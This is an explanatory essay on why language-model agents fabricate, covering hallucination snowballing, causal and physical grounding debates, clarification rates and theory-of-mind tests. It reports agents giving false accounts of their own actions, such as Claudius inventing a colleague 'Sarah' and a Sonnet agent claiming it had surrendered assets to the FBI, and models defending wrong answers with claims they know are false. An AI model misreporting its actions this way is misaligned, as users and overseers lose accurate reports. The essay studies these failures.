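Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models make false claims to support earlier ones even when they can recognise the new claims as false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, the second about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities.

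The questions were too hard for the models to answer in a single step, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time and then had to justify that answer. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685. GPT-4 answered only about 17 per cent of the questions correctly and ChatGPT about 40 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then put the false supporting claims to the same models in new conversations. GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of them as false and ChatGPT 67 per cent. A tendency to answer "no" can't fully explain these results. It would help on this check, where the right answer was always "no", but the original mistake on the senator and flight questions was to answer "yes". Missing knowledge doesn't explain the fabrications well either, since the models usually gave the right answer when the earlier mistake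 wasn't in the conversation.

Telling the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors, to none on the senator questions and at most 30 per cent on the flight questions. But in about 95 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it supported its answer with claims it could recognise as false. These models are now old, and newer ones commonly reason before they answer, so they don't have to commit to "Yes" or "No" at the start. A wrong step in the reasoning can still affect later steps.

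A more recent study, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in longer answers. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was unsupported, and the ratio rose to 2.85 in larger models. Unsupported claims cluster partly because a model that knows little about a topic gets many things about it wrong. When the comparison included only answers with both kinds of claim, the ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71. A higher ratio doesn't mean that larger models make more mistakes overall, because the ratio can also rise when a model makes fewer unsupported claims after supported ones.

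In Vending-Bench, the simulated shop, an agent's false statement could change how it interpreted a true observation. In the run that ended with a report to the FBI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced the closure of its business. The continuing $2 fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent treated the closure as settled. It later wrote that it had surrendered all its assets to the FBI, although it had only sent an email.

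In another run, Sonnet sold little because it hadn't understood how to stock the machine, but it attributed the poor sales to the location and began looking into permits for a new site. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began writing its tool requests as ordinary sentences, which the software couldn't execute, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Backlund and Petersson describe this as forgetting the format. Self-delusion would also predict it, since each wrongly formatted message makes the next one more likely, just as each play on the wrong slot machine made another more likely.

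They also gave GPT-4o mini agents memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to a general decline in performance on longer inputs, though it would also make sense if the extra history consisted largely of the agent's own mistakes. Results varied so much between runs that five runs of each version are too few to be conclusive.

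Notes can preserve a false statement after it has dropped out of the recent history, as happened with the AI Village's imaginary mailing list. They don't seem to have caused the trouble in the Sonnet runs, because Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them back. Ortega and colleagues say that an observed symbol and the same symbol produced by the agent are best treated as entirely different symbols. This suggests that agents that do read their notes should record where each piece of information came from. The note "Sarah confirmed the order", for example, doesn't show whether the information came from an email or from the agent's own draft.

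### Whether errors must accumulate

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, has argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long outputs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and no later token can bring it back, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

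With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the probability that a 100-token answer contains no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a 500-token answer, it is below 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but because of snowballing they tend to cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of a model's claims are unsupported. If these errors are independent, about 12 per cent of answers with twenty claims will have none. If an unsupported claim makes the next one 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported, the figure rises to about 17 per cent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. The remaining answers therefore contain more errors on average than the formula predicts.

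The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each step, and a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step it spends off track, it will be on track about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. GPT-6 Astra's success at long games with unfamiliar rules and Gemini 2.0 Flash's late recovery in Vending-Bench are both hard to reconcile with inevitable decline.

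So LeCun's formula describes an agent that never corrects itself. Whether a real agent resembles it depends on how often the agent gets evidence of its mistakes, which may come from a robot's senses or a software agent's tool results. It also depends on how the agent responds to that evidence. Sonnet was charged $2 every day, which was evidence of its mistake, but it misread the charge.

### Causal parrots

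Some researchers doubt that language models have any causal understanding. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that models repeat causal facts from their training text without being able to work them out. The paper accepts that observations alone can't determine what would happen under intervention, but it points out that a model's observations can include causal conclusions other people have already reached. For example, someone can measure temperatures at many altitudes, infer that altitude affects temperature, and write this on Wikipedia. A language model trained on that page receives the conclusion as just another observation.

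Zečević and colleagues express this idea with structural causal models, sets of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.791, probably because wealth increases both. One causal model describes chocolate, prizes and wealth. A second, which they call a meta model, describes statements about the first, such as "chocolate doesn't cause Nobel prizes". Observing these statements is enough to answer a question about intervention in the first model.

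They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the relevant fact was in its training data. Proving this would require identifying the source of those facts and showing that repeating them was the best way to reduce the training error, and they consider both practically infeasible. Their experiments test only whether models give the right answers. The table shows results without worked examples in the prompt.

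| Model | Everyday physics, 36 questions | Chains of causes, 20 questions | Chains with invented words, 6 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 0 right |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 3 right |
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 0 right |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | 6 right |

In a chain question, the model reads, for instance, that A causes B and B causes C, and must say whether A causes C. The weak scores of the three older models fit the image of a parrot with a poor memory. Zečević and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have seen the first two sets of questions in training, because they had published an earlier version of the work. Its results with invented words are harder to explain this way, because no encyclopedia describes what a "Quab" or a "Blaong" causes, so GPT-4 had to use the premises in the question. It may have learned the general form of such arguments from text, but applying that form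 to new content is more than reciting a fact.

GPT-4 did less well when asked which variables caused which others in five published examples. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links it found, ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. In a sixth example, about a burglar alarm, two of the variables were phone calls from neighbours called John and Mary. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about these particular people, which would have been the right answer from an agent asked about a colleague it didn't know. Zečević and colleagues left that example unscored, partly because a model could avoid errors by replying this way to every question.

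### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) object that passive learning needn't be limited to observations. A scientific paper reports interventions and their results, and the interventions remain interventions when someone else reads about them. A learner could therefore learn from text a method for discovering causes, and later use it in situations the text never described, if it can act in them.

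They tested this with a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned only by imitating records of the expert. D never affected E in these records, even indirectly, but it was a major cause of E in the test, so the network had to discover a link it had never encountered. The network earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than those of simpler rules based on correlations or on the biggest change seen so far.

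In a harder version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had seen no experiments on that combination in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It played games in which colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, but it wasn't told which feature mattered. To find out, it could alter an object to make it unique in one of these features, pick it up and see whether that earned a reward. The prompt contained four example games, each with a reward that depended on one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then solve games that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

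These results show that learning from text can produce more than recited causal facts, but not that pretrained models usually experiment well. The systems were small, the choice of experiments was narrow, and Chinchilla needed a carefully selected prompt. Lampinen and colleagues expect actively trained models to develop more robust strategies.

The results are also compatible with self-delusion, because the two experts differ. Ortega's expert knew where the prize was beforehand, so his choice revealed its location. Lampinen's expert started out as ignorant as the learner and had to experiment to find out, so imitating him meant learning how to experiment. Training text contains both kinds of author. A programmer's account of tracking down a fault records the search. A business email saying that Sarah confirmed the order usually leaves out the writer's conversation with her, so someone who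 imitates it learns to report a confirmation but not to obtain one.

### Recent tests of agents as experimenters

Newer models still have trouble with causal questions. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe language models as brittle on counterfactual questions despite high scores on other reasoning tests. They developed a way to check whether a model handles interventions and counterfactuals consistently, without needing the correct answers. Discarding answers that failed the check improved performance in several model families.

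Other tests in 2026 let agents choose experiments on randomly generated systems, so that remembered facts could not help them. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents a limited number of interventions to find out which variables affected which. PC, a conventional statistical method, combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions, reached an F1 score of 42.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 31.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4 reached 22.9 per cent, slightly below the 23.6 per cent for random guesses. Deb and colleagues say the benchmark still needs calibration, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The type of error is more informative. PC left many links undecided but was usually right about those it reported, while the language models reported too many. Access to statistical tools often made the models abstain more without making their experiments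 more useful.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu and Peng, 2026) separates agents' choice of experiments from their interpretation of the results. It attributes 94.5 per cent of the agents' mistakes to poorly designed experiments, and the agents did much better when given well-chosen evidence. Allowing them more resources did not reliably help. These results need not contradict Lampinen and colleagues' findings, because their network had an expert's procedure to imitate, while these agents had to devise their own.

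There is also some evidence that agents make too little use of the results of their actions. *ACED-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model agents behaved much the same when researchers shuffled the feedback they received. An agent that learned from the effects of its actions, as Ortega and colleagues recommend, should have behaved differently.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, found that GPT-5.2 could give correct answers without recovering the causes behind them. When it could only observe systems with six variables, it solved 92 per cent of the tasks, but its F1 score for the causal links was 0.471. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since observation alone often can't determine the direction of a link. Agents understood the system better when they could combine observation with intervention, but they tended to stop investigating too early. Having them check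 their conclusions against the evidence reduced this problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku also investigated too little in Vending-Bench, where it checked its inventory only once.

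## Physical grounding: whether words can be tied to things without senses

According to the argument's second premise, language models also lack physical grounding, a connection to things through the senses and bodily action. The strongest version of this claim is that a model's words are not about anything. On this view, "refrigerator" is a string that tends to appear near certain other strings, and nothing in the model connects statements about refrigerators, true or false, to actual refrigerators. Philosophers debated this problem long before chatbots existed.

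### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something in themselves, not only to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to more strings, so it never learns what any of them stands for. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. A Chinese speaker can use the same dictionary because she already knows what many of its words stand for.

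Harnad's solution required senses, but only for some words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the steps. An object leaves a pattern on the sense organs, which produces an "iconic" representation, a kind of copy. The system reduces this to a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and combinations of them can define all the other words. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra without having seen one before.

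A model trained only on text has no elementary symbols of this kind. Harnad writes in *Language writ large* that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that some of their apparent coherence might come from constraints inherent in human language at large scale.

### The octopus and the bear

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models with a story. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands communicate by telegraph through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one castaway in the other's place.

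The argument behind the story has five steps.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. Training text contains only the expressions.
3. No learner can work out the intentions from the expressions alone.
4. A model trained only on text therefore does not learn meaning.
5. Sooner or later, its use of language will diverge from that of someone who has learned it.

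The octopus manages small talk well. When the castaway invents a coconut catapult and asks for comments on the design, vague praise may be enough. Later, an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks she has grabbed. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus could not help, because it doesn't know what any of her words stand for. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which continued it with "You're not going to get away with this!"

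This philosophical example comes closest to the claim about agents in unfamiliar situations. The octopus has encountered nothing like a bear attack and can only send signals that seem likely. But the story doesn't explain why it would send bad advice instead of abstaining. The castaways must sometimes have telegraphed "I don't understand", so the octopus could send that reply too.

The octopus in the story has neither seen a bear nor overheard much about bears or weapons. A language model lacks only the experience of seeing one, because people have published plenty of advice about bears. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that models already often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

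The castaway whom the octopus impersonates couldn't see the bear either. He would have to answer from what he remembered about animals and sticks, some of which he might have learned from books. Only the woman being chased could use her senses at that moment, for example to find out whether a stick breaks.

The fifth step has therefore been a poor prediction about the questions people ask chatbots, but the fourth could still be true. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways might never notice the switch, yet the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing in themselves. Researchers disagree about whether to trust that intuition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether text alone could give a model any real understanding of language.

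### Meaning from relations between concepts

The first step assumes that meaning depends on a connection to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this and argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and people learn what these are from how they relate to other ideas. Knowing what "larger" means is partly knowing that if one refrigerator is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third. If they are right, researchers can't tell from a model's training data whether it has learned meanings, and would have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

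This is a good reply for words like "larger", but it is weaker for names. A model could know everything about how "Sarah" relates to other words in business emails without being able to tell whether a particular firm employs a Sarah. Fictional things can have roles as rich as those of real ones. The fictional address 742 Evergreen Terrace has a town, neighbours and a family of five. Claudius could have understood the address well in this sense and still have claimed to sign a contract there.

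### Names that refer through other people

Another reply accepts that words need a connection to things but denies that each speaker has to make it personally. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that ants that happen to trace the letters "Peano" in the sand don't refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. They contrast the ants with Luke, who has read a single line about Peano and wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Luke still refers to Peano when he writes the name, because he has joined a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

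Suppose Luke has never met Peano and his beliefs about him are wrong. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano, and neither acquaintance nor knowledge can explain why. Luke's only connection to Peano is a line of text he has read. A language model has read many such lines, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its words may refer in the same way.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that a program needs very little for its words to refer to things. A program that only copies long stretches of text inherits reference from the people who wrote them, as a photocopier does. Even a program that picks single words at random takes each word from someone who meant something by it, though any sentence the words form has no more meaning than one the wind happens to shape in sand dunes. The harder cases are those in which a model uses a new name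 for something new, because the name has no earlier use to inherit reference from.

"Sarah" is harder to tie to a particular person than "Peano" because millions of people have that name, and the habits of English speakers don't determine which of them a given email is about. Normally the writer's intention settles it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* generalises from such cases, arguing that all words need a speaker's intentions to fix their meaning and that language models lack the required attitudes. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, this seems too strong for "Peano", but it is a difficulty for common first names. Claudius's phrase "Sarah at Andon Labs" was more specific than the name alone, but nobody fit that description.

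### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look to a model's training for the connection between words and things. They call their version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because a language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding, which the table illustrates with examples.

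| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | "Refrigerator" and the one in the office |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and sensory or motor ones | "Refrigerator" and the feel of its cold door |
| Relational | Words and other words | "Refrigerator" and "appliance" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a word | Agreement on which refrigerator they mean |
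| Epistemic | Words and a store of facts | "Refrigerator" and an inventory record |

In their view, only referential grounding connects words to things in the world rather than just to other representations. Harnad's own solution connects words to sensory representations but doesn't explain how those come to be about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

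The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for grounding. A system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process, such as evolution, learning or training, must have given that state the function of carrying that information.

A model can meet the first condition indirectly through text, since most people who write about refrigerators have seen one. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the later training that pushes a model towards accurate and helpful answers. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, then its function is to carry information about uranium. They are less sure that text prediction alone could be enough, and find this most plausible in narrow domains such as board games.

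Whether the second condition holds depends on what training rewarded. People can easily check answers about capital cities, so training can favour states that track the truth about them. Where answers are hard to check, training may favour states that track what looks right to the rater. Transluce raised a similar possibility about o3's claims to have run code. Training can give a model a general ability to track who said what in a conversation, but it is unlikely to have given Claudius any state whose function was to track who worked for Andon Labs.

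Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. When a language model translates spoken commands into a robot's movements, its words don't acquire new referents just because another part of the machine moves. They see more promise in robots whose training links perception, action and success.

One reader of their summary on the Brains Blog objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. They had already said they were writing about representation, not understanding. Another reader pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for grounding, then grounding in this sense can't be what stops a speaker from inventing colleagues.

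### Language as something people do

Supporters of the enactive approach, which treats thinking as something a living body does in its surroundings, believe this debate starts from a mistaken assumption. In their 2024 paper *Large models of what?*, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue that language is a way of acting, not a body of text that a model could capture. They say models lack three features of human language: it is embodied, people take part in it together, and it is precarious, meaning that speakers have something at stake.

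The main example is "algospeak", wording people adopt online to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". People changed the word because they had something to lose if a platform hid their posts. A model trained on those posts would learn the new word without having had that reason to invent it.

The replies about reference don't answer this objection, because it concerns what a speaker is doing, not what the words are about. The objection may help explain why Claudius's inventions had so little effect on its behaviour, since a human shop manager who claimed to have held a meeting that never happened would risk his job. It explains less well why Claudius invented things at all, since some people do the same despite having bodies and reputations.

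### Comparing human and model concepts

Millière (2026) traces disputes like these to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more thought experiments are unlikely to end them. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick proposes looking for measurable differences between concepts learned with and without grounding. If there are none, there is little reason to say that grounding matters.

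Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using existing human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 features. Seven features weren't directly about the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, including smell and taste. The last five measured how strongly they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body, for example how far people experience a flower "using actions from torso".

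Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and collected each model's ratings four times. Because people also disagree with each other, the benchmark was how closely one person's ratings resembled another's. The table shows the number of features for which there was no credible evidence that a model's ratings resembled people's less than people's ratings resembled each other's.

| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensorimotor, of 7 | Sensory, of 6 | Motor, of 5 |
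|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A second test considered several features together. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles once they take its look and taste into account. Xu and colleagues measured whether models placed words near each other as people do. The OpenAI models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, but 0.21 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. Controlling for how concrete the words were made little difference to the results for individual features.

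Training on images seemed to help. Xu and colleagues correlated human ratings on each feature with ratings for vision, and found a correlation of 0.69 for ease of picturing and 0.01 for taste. These correlations accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation across features in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent for Gemini compared with PaLM. They present the link between image training and improvement as an association, because the models also differed in ways that their developers don't disclose.

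The results for taste suggest that those other differences mattered. GPT-3.5's average gap from human agreement on taste was 2.79 times the typical spread of the scores. GPT-4's was only 0.05 times, although it can't taste and pictures should reveal little about flavour. Gemini also learned from images, but its gap was 5.03 times the spread.

Further training on numbers can narrow the gap as well. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning models on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantively improved their performance on this task. The models acquired no new senses, but they may have learned facts about human experience, or only how people use the rating scale.

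Other research has found that text contains a surprising amount of information about perception. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only models represented colour words with a standard map of how similar different colours look to people. The two agreed significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour codes with their names, or of positions on a small grid with words like "left". The largest version could then name some colours and directions that the examples had left out, so the concepts it had learned from text already had a structure that a few examples could connect to colour codes or grid positions. Xu and colleagues point out that people who are blind from birth also learn a good deal about colour from language.

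Qiu (2025) goes further and concludes that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone, citing similarities with human judgments and brain activity. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, who also found close agreement on many features, as long as "human-like" doesn't mean alike in every respect. Models seem to learn a lot from text about how things look and less about what it is like to handle them. The rating study used models from 2023, so the size of the gap may have changed.

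None of these measurements shows that missing sensory knowledge makes agents fabricate. Xu and colleagues asked about typical human experience rather than particular events. When Claudius said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, it used both words correctly and chose clothes that go together. Knowing more about how a blazer feels would not have helped it recognize that it wasn't wearing one.

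### Words that refer in sentences that are false

For fabrication, the important distinction is between what a word refers to and whether a statement using it is true. A word can refer to something even when the statement about it is false. Luke, for example, says that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem, and he is wrong because the name "Peano" refers to Peano. If it referred to whoever proved the theorem, his statement would be true.

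Suppose Andon Labs had employed a Sarah who regularly emailed Claudius. Her name would then refer to her by any of the standards above, but Claudius could still have reported a conversation with her that never happened. In the real case, "Andon Labs" referred to the firm but "Sarah" referred to no one there, and the claim was false because the firm had no such employee.

Having senses doesn't guarantee that a word refers to something real, either. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which became known as Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it through telescopes, but it didn't exist.

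Even if a language model's words aren't about anything, that doesn't explain why it fabricates. Its true answers would lack meaning too, so the lack of meaning can't explain why it gives true answers in some situations and false ones in others. A model whose words do refer to things can still be wrong about those things.

A weaker version of the argument, about what an agent can check, still holds. Claudius couldn't look at its own shelves and could learn about them only from people or software. Training on images would not have changed this, because photographs of other shelves don't show what is on this one today. Claudius would have needed to use a camera in the shop.

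This version best fits claims about stock and deliveries. It fits the blazer claim less well, because Claudius's instructions already ruled that claim out. It doesn't fit the claim about Sarah at all, because a camera pointed at the refrigerator wouldn't have shown who worked for Andon Labs.

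## Social grounding: knowing who people are and what they have agreed to

A shop manager finds out who works for a supplier by asking, and what the supplier has promised by getting someone there to say so. The argument's second premise is that predicting text doesn't give a model this kind of knowledge. A model does learn a lot from text about how people generally deal with each other, so the premise is most plausible for knowledge of particular people, roles and promises.

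### How people reach an understanding

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and take each other to share. People add to it together in conversation, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. The philosophers discussed above use that word for a connection between words and things.

Clark and Brennan quote a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first spoke, because Barbara hadn't understood it. Every contribution needs a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. The understanding only has to be good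 enough for the purpose at hand, so someone taking down a book's identification number repeats it back, while someone listening to gossip can just nod.

Researchers use the term "grounding acts" for the moves that build common ground. Barbara's question was one such act, a request for clarification. People confirm that they have understood by saying "uh huh", repeating what they heard or giving a fitting reply. They also repair misunderstandings, as in a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote. A woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, he replies that he is very ticklish, and she explains that she means where he lives.

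Speakers can also invite correction in advance. In one experiment, a person described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", in a questioning tone to check whether the description was good enough. Claudius could have asked Andon Labs, "Is Sarah the right person to ask about restocking?", and somebody could have told it that no Sarah worked there.

A model can learn from its training data that suppliers have contacts, contracts need signatures and customers haggle, but not what Andon Labs promised Claudius, because any promise between them was made after training. An agreement also requires the other side to accept, and Claudius invented both sides of the conversation it reported having with Sarah.

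### How often models ask and confirm

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people at the same points in the same conversations. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charitable donation. At each of this person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

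| Conversation | Act | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| Emotional support | Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Emotional support | Clarification | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| English lesson | Follow-up question | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| English lesson | Acknowledgement | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| English lesson | Clarification | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Request for donation | Follow-up question | 8.2 | 1.7 |
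| Request for donation | Acknowledgement | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Request for donation | Clarification | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than a person's to contain a grounding act. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checked what she meant by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her on the responsibility.

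Preference training seems to be part of the cause. It pushes a model towards whichever of two answers a judge preferred. The more of this training Shaikh and colleagues gave a small model, the less it agreed with people about when to use each grounding act. Training on example conversations had no such effect. In their preference data, 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, but models trained on human preferences showed similar declines.

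Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised follow-up questions to 42 per cent of its messages in the emotional-support conversations, well above the human rate, but it still often asked at different points from people. An agent that questions everything would be tiresome to work with, so agents also have to recognise when they need to ask.

These models are old, and the conversations were simulated. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations between people and chatbots running on OpenAI's models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns and the users in 6 per cent. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants.

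In a third collection, a person played the assistant and also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns, so the chatbots' similar rate is weak evidence of a failing on their part. But users restated or corrected their requests in about 23 per cent of turns with the chatbots, compared with about 7 per cent with the human assistant. The tasks differed, however, and Shaikh and colleagues caution against direct comparisons.

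Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one set of logs, the probability that a user was trying to fix a misunderstanding was 12 per cent at the start and 30 per cent after a message in which the user had already tried to fix one. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but some requests are probably harder than others.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart", called for a question from the model. Seven models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random between clarifying, following up and doing neither. They got 96 per cent right when no question was needed and 2 per cent when one was. The 2 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem. A program selected the requests by predicting how users would continue, and it classed "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification,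 though many people would be content with a list of causes. The newest model tested was o3-mini, from early 2025.

Neither study measured fabrication, but a model that answers without asking may state an assumption as fact. DeepSeek-chat did this when Huang Jie asked who had organised the meeting.

### What tests of mind-reading measure

An agent that was good at working out what people know and believe might need to ask less. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate.

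In one test of whether models can track false beliefs, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate, and the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that the model performed about as well as nine-year-olds on such tests. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made the bag transparent, but the model still gave "chocolate" a 95 per cent probability as Sam's belief. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model predicted that Mark himself would think it was in the basket. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski's later study used forty newly written tasks, on which GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. The error with the transparent bag may reflect a gap in physical common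 sense. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it.

Newer models pass most of these tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on one new story for each of Ullman's alterations. None of the models fully solved the two stories in which a character returns to a room where the moved object is in plain sight. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. It seems to have followed the wrong analogue, as Claudius may have done. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the story is hard for a system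 that can't picture the room. The test has too few stories to decide between these explanations.

A harder test requires a model to track who knows what. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player had a profession. One word suited the first player's profession, another suited the second's, a third was loosely related to both, and the last was a common word related to neither. If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should pick the word that suits the second player. If neither knows, they should pick the unrelated word.

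Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice when at least one player knew the other's profession. It struggled when neither did, unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the fourteen models made the expected choice only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when one player knew, and they often treated their own private knowledge as shared. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the word lists, which may have helped it.

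An agent at work that treats private information as shared could think a supplier had accepted a plan that was only in the agent's own notes. But these tests give the players every fact they need, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent would know whether Sarah existed.

### Three failures in the second phase of Project Vend

In the second phase of the shop experiment, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and reported to a chief executive agent that Anthropic named Seymour Cash. Anthropic's December 2025 report describes three social failures.

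The first arose from a vote on what to call the chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

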